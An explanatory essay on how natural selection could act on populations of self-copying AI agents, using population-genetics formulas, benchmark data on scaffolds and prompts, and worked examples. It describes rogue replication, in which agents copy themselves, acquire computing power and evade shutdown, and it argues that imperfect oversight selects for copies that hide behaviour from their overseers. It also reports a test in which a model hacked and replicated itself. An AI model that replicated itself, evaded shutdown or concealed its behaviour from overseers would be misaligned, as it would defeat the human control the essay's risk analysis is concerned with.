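# Variation and Selection in Replicating AI Populations

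## What does it mean for AI copies to improve by selection?

Selection among AI copies happens when agents copy themselves and the kinds that survive and copy best come to make up a larger share of the population. The idea comes from biology. In 1858, Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed natural selection to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings without a designer. Individuals differ, some differences help them survive and breed, and offspring inherit those differences, so the helpful ones spread. Similarly, if AI agents copy themselves, and the copies differ in ways that they pass on to their own copies, the population can become better at surviving and spreading without any agent or person intending it.

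### What an AI agent is, and how one copies itself

Current AI agents are built around a language model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. On its own, a model only turns text into more text. Ordinary software called the scaffold feeds the model its input, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats the loop until the task ends. The agent also has a prompt, a set of standing instructions often kept in a plain text file, and usually a memory, notes that carry over from one session to the next. Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently because their prompts or memories differ.

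Copying an agent means starting another agent from some or all of these parts. Under the strictest definition, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent self-replicates when it deploys a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its model weights, application code and runtime environment. A model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent that works at a command line could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance, as Hintze points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). Many agents have no access to such a file because the model runs on a company's servers and the scaffold only sends requests to it. These agents can still copy themselves in a looser sense by starting a second scaffold with the same instructions and connecting it to the same model.

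In November 2024 the evaluation group METR set out a scenario, rogue replication, in which copying of this kind escapes human control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a compact version, in which an agent, or a small set of agents, becomes able to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population sustains itself and keeps running after the task its owners gave it has ended, without anyone's authorisation, and no single party can shut all of it down. Selection begins once the copies differ. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), in autonomous replication, copies that are better at avoiding detection, earning money or resisting interference displace the others.

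### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The individuals in a population must differ (variation). The different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three hold. He stressed that the conditions don't require any particular mechanism of inheritance, so they can apply to culture as well as genes. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster than the other.

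Lewontin's most striking example of selection involved nonliving molecules. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a template molecule. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, and under some conditions the mutant molecules copied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and ordinary RNA every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness depends on its surroundings, and this is also true of an AI agent on a rented server.

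For AI copies, a variant is a group of copies that share a heritable difference from the others, meaning one they pass on to the copies they make. Fitness is the average number of working copies a copy makes, counting only those that can make copies themselves. An agent that launches fifty copies has a fitness of zero if each has a fault that stops it from launching any more. Hintze, whose replicators are small language models, likewise counts only offspring that can reproduce. Selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs because some variants leave more copies than others.

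### A hundred copies and three instruction files

Suppose that 100 copies of one model run on rented machines, with the same weights and scaffold but different instruction files. Forty copies carry file A, and another forty carry file B, which gives the same instructions in a different order that has no effect. The remaining twenty carry file C, which has an extra line telling the copy to check that the rent on its machine is paid before starting other work. The hosting company switches off any machine whose rent lapses. Over a week, half of the copies with file A or B lose their machines, but only a quarter of the copies with file C do. At the end of the week, each surviving copy starts two new copies, gives each the same file it carried, and closes down.

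After the first week, 20 copies with file A, 20 with file B and 15 with file C are left. They try to start 40, 40 and 30 new copies, a total of 110. The company has room for 100, so ten launches fail, regardless of which file they carry. The number of copies with file C has risen from 20 to about 27. If this happens every week, it reaches about 36 after two weeks, 46 after three and 56, a majority, after four. After nine weeks, about 91 of the 100 copies carry file C.

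Over nine weeks, the expected share of copies surviving a week rose from 55% to about 73%, but no single copy got better at anything. A copy with file A was exactly as likely to lose its machine in the ninth week as in the first. No agent compared the files or chose among them, and the company that switched off the machines did not care what the files contained. Selection explains how the extra line became common, but not where it came from.

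The files also differ in fitness. A copy with file C leaves one and a half successors on average, before accounting for the shortage of room, while a copy with file A or B leaves one. An old worry is that such definitions are circular. If the fittest are simply those that leave the most copies, then "the fittest survive" is true by definition and explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the classical problem of fitness. One common solution is to define fitness as the number of copies a variant should be expected to leave, given its traits and environment. In the example, the line about rent causes the difference, and the estimate of one and a half is made before the week begins, so the count at the end of the week could show that it was wrong.

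### Drift

Files A and B have the same fitness, so on average they stay level with each other. In an actual run, though, luck partly determines which machines go dark, so in some week file A might have 24 survivors and file B 17, instead of 20 each. The next week starts from those numbers and is also subject to luck, and over many weeks one file may vanish though it was no worse than the other. This is drift, a change in heritable traits that selection does not act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large sample will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, while a small one may not, which is why drift is stronger in small populations.

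Bad luck can also remove a useful variant. If only one copy had carried file C at the start, the file would have had at least a one in four chance of disappearing in the first week. Philosophers of biology have argued over whether to call such an accident drift or an unlikely result of selection. In Roberta Millstein's view, as the encyclopedia describes it, the answer depends on the process and not the outcome. If a heritable difference is causally relevant to reproductive success, the process is selection, even in a week when the better variant loses. By that test, changes in the relative numbers of files A and B are drift, while changes in the relative numbers of A and C are selection with some noise.

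### Where the conditions are loose

Lewontin's list is a good first check, but it has gaps, some of which matter for software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which two variants leave the same average number of offspring, but the population still evolves because one variant reproduces twice as fast. An instruction file that led its copies to reproduce every three days instead of every seven would spread this way, so the time between generations needs watching as well as the number of copies.

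The philosopher Samir Okasha found another gap. Suppose some copies with a helpful trait leave many successors that fail to inherit it, while others with the same trait pass it on faithfully but leave few. The trait is then associated with success, and offspring on average resemble their parents, but the trait need not spread. For it to spread, the parents with many successors must be the ones whose successors carry the trait. The Price equation accounts for this by splitting evolutionary change into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance.

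Some theorists would drop reproduction from the list. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, from October 2026, presents simulations supporting the view that a population can evolve by selection even if its members never reproduce. In the example, if none of the 100 agents could make copies, file C's share would still grow for a while, because agents with file A or B would disappear sooner. But the total would shrink every week, and such a process can only sort the agents that already exist.

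### Selection, learning and self-modification

AI systems also change in ways that alter an individual copy, which are easy to confuse with selection. A copy with file A might learn within its own lifetime, for example by noticing on its third day that the payment page logs users out after ten minutes, recording this in its memory, and managing better for the rest of the week. Or the copy might work out why machines keep shutting down and add a line about rent to its own instructions. This is deliberate self-modification, in which an agent changes itself or its successor to improve at something. The large AI companies are investing heavily in it, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, with agents that refine their own prompts, memory structures, use of tools and even weights.

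Two thought experiments show how selection differs from learning and self-modification. If no copy could alter its weights, instructions or memory, learning and self-modification would stop, but file C would keep spreading. If every copy had to leave exactly one successor, file C would stop spreading while the copies kept learning and rewriting themselves.

In practice the processes interact. When a copy passes its memory to its successors, what it learned becomes a heritable difference that selection can act on. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) borrows two terms from biology, using "Darwinian evolution" for selection among existing model or agent variants and "Lamarckian evolution" for later models or agents inheriting improvements that earlier ones learned. Selection can also act on deliberate changes. An agent may add the line about rent on purpose, and the line may then spread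 because copies that have it last longer. The line would then be common because of selection, even though an agent designed it, so knowing that an agent improved itself is not enough to explain how the population improved.

### Breeding and running wild

Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to breeding, in which people decide which dogs or pigeons reproduce. AI can undergo both human-directed selection, where people decide which variants to keep and copy, and undirected selection, where variants spread or vanish depending on how well they survive and replicate in their surroundings. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made nearly the same distinction in a 2026 article, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In their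 "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments and human control erodes.

The difference can reverse the result. If an engineer takes charge of the 100 copies and deletes every copy that spends time on rent when it should be working, File C disappears within weeks, though the files are the same as before. Most AI selection is now like the engineer's. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) observes that humans decide, "at least initially", which systems receive computing resources and therefore which lineages grow.

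Selection of AI agents can fall between deliberate human choice and a process in which no one decides. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list pressures that might act on AI agents: rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival and evasion. A benchmark is a human criterion even when a script applies it and nobody reads the scores. When agents are selected by survival or evasion, no one decides which ones persist. Market performance is harder to classify, because customers choose individual products but nobody chooses the overall result. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), treats the difference as one of degree. He compares current AI development to domestication, which meets the minimal definition of natural selection but is guided by people who can plan ahead and breed for docility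 if they choose. He was largely responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will give AI systems selfish drives.

Humans may also direct selection less completely than they suppose, because a breeder can select only on what she can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour in tests, which leaves little chance of catching rare and catastrophic failures. If an engineer deletes only the copies she sees attending to the rent, copies that do it out of her sight will survive, and undirected selection will continue in a population she believes she is breeding. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the three researchers' work from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, uses antibiotics to illustrate the general point that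 imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps to escape it.

### What selection has to work with

Once every copy carries file C, three in four survive the week, and selection has no remaining differences to act on. Any further gain needs a new heritable difference. Living things have a steady supply of these because they cannot copy their genes without some errors. Software can be copied without errors, so Hintze concludes that a language model that replicates by copying its own weight file does not evolve at all. But an agent is more than its weights. Rana and Singh note that prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) can also persist from copy to copy, and that rewriting, fine-tuning or merging can change them.

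So for any real population of AI copies, we first need to find out how much heritable difference there is to select from, and then how quickly selection can act on it. In the example, file C needed four generations to become the majority, which took a month because each generation lasted a week. Copies that reproduced every hour would have needed only four hours. A file that cut losses only from 50 in 100 to 49 would have needed many times as many generations.

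## What do copies inherit, and how do they come to differ?

A copy can inherit any part of its parent that exists as a file. The weights, scaffold, prompt and memory are copied and changed in different ways, and the weights come in full, compressed and fine-tuned versions.

| What a copy can inherit | How it copies | What changes it | Cost of a change | Effect of a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
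| Full weight file | Byte for byte | Training | High | Graded if from training; a stray error does nothing or breaks the model |
| Compressed weights | Byte for byte, once they exist | Compressing the original at a different setting | Low: minutes to hours of computing | Graded: heavier compression, weaker model |
| Fine-tunes and adapters | Byte for byte | More training, or merging with another model | Moderate: data and rented processors | Graded |
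| Scaffold code | Byte for byte, often by a fresh download | Edits and software updates | Low | Often breaks the copy, otherwise graded |
| Prompt or persona file | Exactly if the agent copies the file, loosely if it rewrites it | Edits by the agent, its users or other agents | Almost nothing | Graded, rarely fatal |
| Stored memory | Same as the prompt | Ordinary use | Nothing extra | Graded, and builds up over time |

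### Weights

A model with 500 billion weights, each a 16-bit number, takes up about one terabyte. An ordinary copying command reproduces it byte for byte, and any error that did slip in would rarely give selection anything to build on. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes it by at most about 0.1%, which would make no noticeable difference. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent can multiply the weight by 65,536, and a single weight that large can ruin the model's output.

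Useful changes to weights come from training. An agent with data and processors could fine-tune its model, or train an adapter, which is often less than a hundredth of the model's size. People already do this with open models on a large scale, so those models have family trees. An agent that rents its model from a company can change the weights only through the company's fine-tuning service, if it sells one.

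Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. This loses some detail that later copies can't recover, though they reproduce the compressed weights exactly. An agent that compressed its weights to fit a small server would create a new variant that is cheaper to run and slightly less capable.

### Code, instructions and memory

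An agent often doesn't need to copy its scaffold, because it can download the same public version again. Careless edits to code are risky, since one misspelt name can stop the whole program. Careless edits to prompts are less risky, since a misspelt word in an instruction file usually changes nothing, and a badly chosen instruction makes the agent somewhat worse at its work.

The open-source system in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) keeps an agent's text in two files. SOUL.md holds its personality, values and constraints, and MEMORY.md is a log that the software adds to after every exchange. An experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) suggests that these two kinds of text are separate channels of inheritance. The experimenter gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini a self-description that stressed caution, replaced it with one that stressed quick, decisive action, let the agent accumulate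 memories, and then restored the original. The agent still leaned towards quick action. A lineage could therefore pass on a change through its memories even if someone had repaired its self-description.

### Checksums and exact copying

Exact digital copying is the main obstacle to selection among AI copies. If a network flipped one bit in every 10^15, about one in 125 copies of a one-terabyte file (8 × 10^12 bits) would contain an error. But software usually checks for such errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. The receiving machine repeats the calculation and fetches the file again if the results differ. A corrupted file would have about a 1 in 10^77 chance of passing a 256-bit checksum.

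If a population copies only its weights and checks the copies for errors, its members don't differ, so it fails Lewontin's first condition for natural selection, which is variation. The population could still grow or shrink, but selection could not improve it.

The same property could help people keep control. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents should sign each variant, so that they can recognise and revoke it, and should keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tool libraries and adapters as well as merged models. Without such measures, a checksum on the weights does not stop prompts and memories from changing, and people expect memory files to change.

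### Sources of variation

Agents can rewrite their own instructions. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where they needed water to survive. Each agent had a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, which it could revise once it had gathered enough important memories. In one set of runs, 9 of the 25 agents changed their stated boundaries in the condition with the lowest water use, and 4 of 25 did so in each of two harsher conditions. Nearly all the agents died, many presumably before they could revise anything.

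How often the agents changed depended heavily on a scaffold setting, the amount of memory needed to trigger a revision. As Ng and colleagues raised this amount in shorter runs, the number of agents that revised their profiles fell from five to two to one. These were small runs with a single model, and the agents did not reproduce. The researchers also caution that an agent may change its description of itself without changing its behaviour. Still, the runs suggest that in a population of such agents, perhaps a tenth or a third would become new variants within one lifetime.

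People and other software make changes too. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a personal agent system, gives the example of a code reviewer whose persona file gradually came to describe a general assistant. Other agents keep sending it code because its name is still "code-reviewer", and the system has no way to detect the change.

Differences between machines can also matter, though a copy inherits them only if its parent's choice of machine carries over. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had to patch some of the machine images for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a set of software engineering tasks, before two scaffolds would install. Even after that, 13 runs failed because the scaffold's version of a supporting program differed from the grader's.

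An agent can also hand its text to a different base model. If it rents the model, this may take a one-line change to its settings. The effect can be large. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 under the same scaffold raised the share of coding tasks solved from 49.0% to 73.2%. But if a company upgrades a model that every copy uses, the copies all change together, which creates no new differences for selection to act on.

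### Same weights, different scaffolds

Benchmarks give the best available estimate of how large these heritable differences could be. Researchers hold the weights fixed, change the scaffold or the prompt, and compare the scores.

The same model can score very differently with different scaffolds. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 61.7% with a third scaffold, Latch. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models of similar ability on 100 coding tasks, each with three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold had no retries or checks, and the fullest checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Scores varied by 8.5 to 13.0 points between scaffolds for the same model, but by only 2.5 to 5.0 points between models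 with the same scaffold.

A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Starace tested five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. The largest difference between scaffolds for a single model was 28 points, according to *Mingbird* (2026). In one of the analyses, the scaffold that most helped the reference model lowered Claude Haiku's success rate. A scaffold variant that spread among copies running on one model might therefore do badly among copies running on another.

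Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects. They ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks, again with three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the choice of task 32%. The other 65% was variation from run to run, which a copy can't inherit. The scaffold had more effect on the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, likewise showed that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time. For a copy that has to pay its own bills, halving token use could matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

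The results differ partly because stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, at least for familiar work. In the survey of scaffold design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Opus 4.5 still varied by 23 points on the biology tasks, so even a strong model can depend on its scaffold. Some of the measured differences are also noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer service tasks by 0.267, but that was only four tasks out of 15, and repeating a run could change the result by two tasks.

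Researchers have also varied the instructions alone. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests skill packs, folders of instructions, reference material and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. On three combinations of model and scaffold, packs written by people raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points compared with having no packs, while packs the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 7,554 of the benchmark's public trials and found an average gain of 18.7 points from the human-written packs, though three tasks with grading or definition problems had gains averaging 74.6 points. The effect was much smaller in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), which tested instruction files for code repositories. Developer-written files helped slightly and model-written files hurt slightly, but neither effect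 was statistically significant, and both kinds of file raised costs.

My reading of these numbers would be misleading if it gave a single figure.

For strong models on familiar work, inherited differences in scaffold and instructions probably change success rates by a few points and cost by up to a factor of two. On unfamiliar work, they may change success rates by 10 to 25 points. Both ranges probably overstate the effect of unplanned changes, because people designed most of these scaffolds and packs to work well. The packs that agents wrote without testing were harmful on average, much as most mutations that have any effect on living things are harmful.

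Selection needs only an occasional improvement, though, as long as something removes the failures. In *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026), an agent rewrote its packs and accepted a fix only when a trial run showed progress on the failure it targeted. Its pass rate on SkillsBench reached 60.7%, higher than with the human-written packs.

### Instructions passed down a chain

An agent that copies its instruction file with an ordinary command passes it on exactly. Errors enter when an agent rewrites the instructions for its successor or condenses its notes to save space. Researchers have studied this inexact copying with variants of the game of telephone, in which each model receives a text from the previous one and passes on its own version.

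Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. The models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicted a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the first:

final value = I + s × initial value

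If s lies between 0 and 1, repeated chains pull every text towards the same value, I / (1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor. The slope s is the fraction of an initial difference that survives each chain. With a slope of 0.3, two texts that start 100 words apart would be 30 words apart after one chain of 50 steps and 9 words apart after two. Biologists similarly measure heritability from the slope of a line that predicts offspring's traits from their parents' traits. Looser instructions produced a stronger pull, and so weaker inheritance. The attractors also differed between models. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini, so lineages running on different models could grow apart even without selection.

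Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran 100 chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash, asking each agent to share the important parts of a news article with the next. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 facts survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50. The town's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedged statements disappeared after one step. In a separate experiment, ten texts that ranged from very tentative to extremely confident converged on a moderate tone, and the variance between them fell by 98.5%.

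If instructions behaved like news articles, the line in file C about paying the rent might survive, while a qualification such as "unless the owner objects" would probably disappear early. Rewriting would also make different files more alike, reducing the variation that selection needs.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a text began as a report that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend, and ended as a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. With one model, news articles lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Restrictive prompts and less random word choice slowed the loss of accuracy.

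Better models also copy more faithfully. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on a series of 20 edits, arranged in pairs so that the second edit of each pair should undo the first. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content and the newer GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. The three best models lost about 25% on average, or roughly 1.4% per edit. Nearly all the models preserved Python code, but they damaged most other kinds of document. Models released since may lose less, and passing on an agent's instructions takes far less work than these edits did. Accidental changes will therefore probably become rarer as models improve, leaving deliberate rewriting as the main source of variation in text.

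### Agents that copy only text

The easiest way for an agent to reproduce is to copy itself without the model weights. An agent that does this, called a personality self-replicator, copies only the small text files that make it distinctive, downloads the scaffold from a public site, and rents a commercial model over the internet. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, the distinctive files total about 50 kilobytes. At 10 megabits per second, uploading them would take 0.04 seconds, while uploading a one-terabyte weight file would take more than nine days.

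To reproduce, such an agent would have to open an account with a hosting company, set up a server, install the scaffold, copy its files and find the money to keep everything running. Adding a line to the persona file or the log would be enough to cause a mutation. Unlike most animals, these agents could also mix text from many sources and deliberately redesign their successors, so selection and self-modification would act on the same files.

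The rented model limits how far the text can evolve. Changes to the files can't take the agent beyond what the model and scaffold together can do, and a commercial model's training keeps the model's character within a fairly narrow range, whatever the prompt. The company that runs the model can also cut the agent off, though it would first have to recognise the agent among its ordinary customers. If few companies offer models good enough to support such agents, those companies have considerable power to stop them.

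That dependence may not last. Once models can reliably copy out their own weights, or open-weight models are good enough to run such agents, an agent beyond human control would usually do better to run its own model, because it would be much harder to shut down. Text-copying and weight-copying agents would then largely merge into one kind, although some agents that couldn't afford the hardware might still copy only their text. Open-weight models were still poor at long tasks when people began to discuss personality self-replicators in early 2026. By October, in the tests by Dan and colleagues, the open-weight Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the coding tasks, against 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, though the gap was wider on a harder subset (88.2% against 98.0%). An agent running on a model like Kimi K3 could pass on its weights exactly, and most of the differences between its descendants would still be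 in their text.

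## How fast can selection improve a population of copies?

Most of the formulas population geneticists use to calculate how quickly selection changes a population apply to AI copies with little change. They describe how fast a helpful variant spreads once it exists and how often a new one appears. The slower of these two processes limits how fast the population improves. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

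### How an existing variant spreads

The easiest way to follow a variant is by its odds, the number of copies that carry it divided by the number that don't. If its carriers leave 1 + s working successors for every one that the other copies leave, the odds multiply by 1 + s in each generation:

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)^t

The number s is the variant's advantage, which biologists call the selection coefficient. File C, with its line about rent, had an advantage of 0.5. It started with 20 copies against 80, so its starting odds were 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 four times gives odds of about 1.27, or a 56% share, which is the majority file C reached after four weeks.

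A variant that grows from 1% of a population to 99% raises its odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes about 96 generations with an advantage of 0.1 and about 23 with an advantage of 0.5.

| Advantage (illustrative) | Generations from 1% to 99% | Generation of an hour | Generation of a day | Generation of a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 | 23 hours | 23 days | Nearly 2 years |
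| 0.1 | 96 | 4 days | 3 months | 8 years |
| 0.01 | 924 | 5 to 6 weeks | 2.5 years | 77 years |

The time a variant takes to spread depends on the logarithm of its odds, so it grows slowly as the starting share shrinks. With an advantage of 0.1, a variant that starts as one copy in a million needs about 193 generations to reach 99%, twice as many as one that starts at 1%. But in the model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best variant starts out rare enough.

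The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the advantage from counts of the copies. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* describes this for two strains of a bacterium competing inside fly cells. The logarithm of the odds, plotted against time, should fall on a straight line whose slope gives the advantage. As an illustration, if a variant's share rose from 10% to 25% in ten generations, its odds would have tripled, which implies an advantage of about 0.12.

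Measuring selection per generation doesn't work well when variants have different generation times. For populations that grow continuously, *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* defines a variant's advantage as the difference between the two growth rates per unit of time. Suppose one variant doubles every three days and another every seven. Their growth rates are about 0.23 and 0.10 per day, and the faster one would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 70 days.

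Real populations follow the formula only roughly. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* traced one helpful mutation in the bacterium *E. coli*. None of 51 clones from generation 500 carried it, 14 of 31 did at generation 1,000, and 29 of 30 did at generation 1,500. Between the last two samples, the odds that a clone carried it grew by about 0.7% per generation, though the small samples make that estimate imprecise. Helpful mutations often spread more slowly than their advantage predicts, because their carriers also compete with bacteria that carry other helpful mutations.

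### How long is a generation?

A generation of an hour is close to what researchers have already seen under favourable conditions. In May 2026, Palisade Research ran a prepared test in which a model made a chain of three self-copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

Generations outside a test would almost certainly last longer. The researchers had prepared an easy environment with no defences, and many attempts in the same project failed. If, for illustration, nine attempts in ten failed and each took as long as a success, the average time per copy would be about nine hours. A real copy would also have to find computing power and, in most cases, money to pay for it. According to Hintze, it would also be hard for a large current model to spread unnoticed because of the computing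 power and storage it needs.

When a population has filled the space available to it, each copy leaves one lasting successor on average, however fast it can copy itself. The generation time then depends on how long copies last. If they run on machines rented by the month, a generation may be closer to a month than to an hour.

### Most helpful variants disappear early

A new variant usually starts as a single copy, and bad luck can remove it before selection has any effect. Suppose that every copy either fails or survives to start two successors, that ordinary copies survive half the time, and that copies with a helpful new line survive 55% of the time, an advantage of 0.1 (all illustrative). The new line disappears if its first copy fails, or if that copy succeeds but the descendants of both successors eventually die out. If q is the chance that the line disappears, then

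q = 0.45 + 0.55 × q²

The solution is about 0.82, so a clearly useful variant has only an 18% chance of lasting.

Geneticists' rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. In a population of constant size, a helpful variant's chance of lasting is about 2s, here 20%. According to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, the chance in the classical model almost never exceeds this and can be much lower. It can be higher when the population keeps growing. A population of agents expanding onto unused machines would therefore lose fewer of its useful variants than one that had run out of room.

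Uneven copying lowers the chance that a beneficial variant lasts. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the more general rule that this chance is about 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, where s is the variant's advantage. Suppose one copy in ten makes ten successors and the rest make none. The average is still one, but the variance is 9, so a variant with an advantage of 0.1 has about a 2% chance of lasting, instead of the 20% it would have with a variance of 1. Agents might well copy in such bursts, since one that finds money and machines can launch many copies at once.

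The rule holds only for small advantages. It would give a single copy with file C a chance of 100%, whereas the longer calculation gives two in three.

### Waiting for something new

New variants that last arrive at a rate equal to the number of copies, times the chance that copying makes a heritable change, times the share of changes that help, times the chance that a helpful change survives its early days:

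lasting improvements per generation = N × u × b × 2s

An illustrative case has a population of 1,000 copies in which one copying in 100 introduces a heritable change, one change in 1,000 is helpful, and each helpful change gives a selective advantage of 0.1. Each generation then brings ten changes. A helpful one appears every 100 generations on average, and only a fifth of those last, so the population gains one lasting improvement about every 500 generations. That takes three weeks if a generation lasts an hour, about 16 months if it lasts a day, and 42 years if it lasts a month.

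Once the improvement arises, it takes about 120 generations to spread from one copy to 99% of the population, so most of the time is spent waiting for it to arise. With 10,000 copies, the wait would fall to 50 generations, while the time needed to spread would rise only to about 145.

Now suppose that a language model rewrites the instructions every time an agent copies itself, and that one rewrite in 20 gives the same advantage of 0.1 (illustrative). Each generation then produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 50 help. By the rule of thumb, ten of those should last. Improvements arrive 5,000 times as often as before.

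The population can't improve 5,000 times as fast, though, because improvements now arise faster than selection can spread them. If ten improvements arrive per generation and each needs about 120 generations to take over, about 1,200 would have to be spreading at once in a population of 1,000. Each copy passes on one whole file, so two good lines that arise in different copies compete, and one usually loses.

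Biologists call this situation the concurrent mutations regime, a term *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses for populations with a large supply of helpful mutations. *The population genetics of collateral resistance and sensitivity* explains that the 2s rule fails in this regime. Many helpful mutations arise in individuals that are already less fit than the leaders, and these mutations have almost no chance of spreading. Mutations whose benefit falls below a certain threshold spread no better than useless ones, and most of the progress comes from larger ones. For agents, this suggests that ten times as many rewrites would bring much less than ten times the progress, and that a few large improvements would matter more than many small ones.

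Improvement could be faster if agents merge text from several files, because they could combine good lines instead of making them compete. But a rate of one helpful rewrite in 20 may be too high for a model that doesn't test its changes, since the untested skill packs in SkillsBench lowered the pass rate on average. A model that rewrites every copy also rewrites the successors of the best ones, and may make them worse.

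### Separating selection from everything else

To see how much of a change comes from selection and how much from rewriting, one can use the Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in the early 1970s. It applies to the average of any measurable trait. The change in the average from one generation to the next is the sum of two parts. The selection part is positive when copies with more of the trait leave more successors. The transmission part is the average difference between successors and their parents, with each parent counted in proportion to the successors it leaves. In symbols:

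change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a copy's trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the average trait of its successors minus its own. Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over all the parents.

File C is a simple example. Let z be 1 for a copy that has the line about rent and 0 for one that doesn't, so the average of z is the share of copies with the line, initially 20%. If agents copy their files exactly, the transmission term is zero. The selection term is 0.08 / 1.1, or about 7 percentage points, which raises the share to 27%.

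Suppose instead that agents rewrite their files when they copy themselves. As an illustration, say a tenth of the successors of copies with the line lose it, and a fifth of the successors of the other copies gain it because their parents worked out for themselves why machines were shutting down. The selection term is still 7 points, but the transmission term is now about 12 points, so the share rises to 39% in one week. Most of that gain comes from agents deliberately changing their successors, which is not selection.

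The second term of the Price equation covers every influence other than selection, as Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, which gives a lightning strike as an example. In a population of copies, these influences include learning that a copy hands to its successors through its memories, garbled paraphrases, and a company's upgrade to a model that every copy uses.

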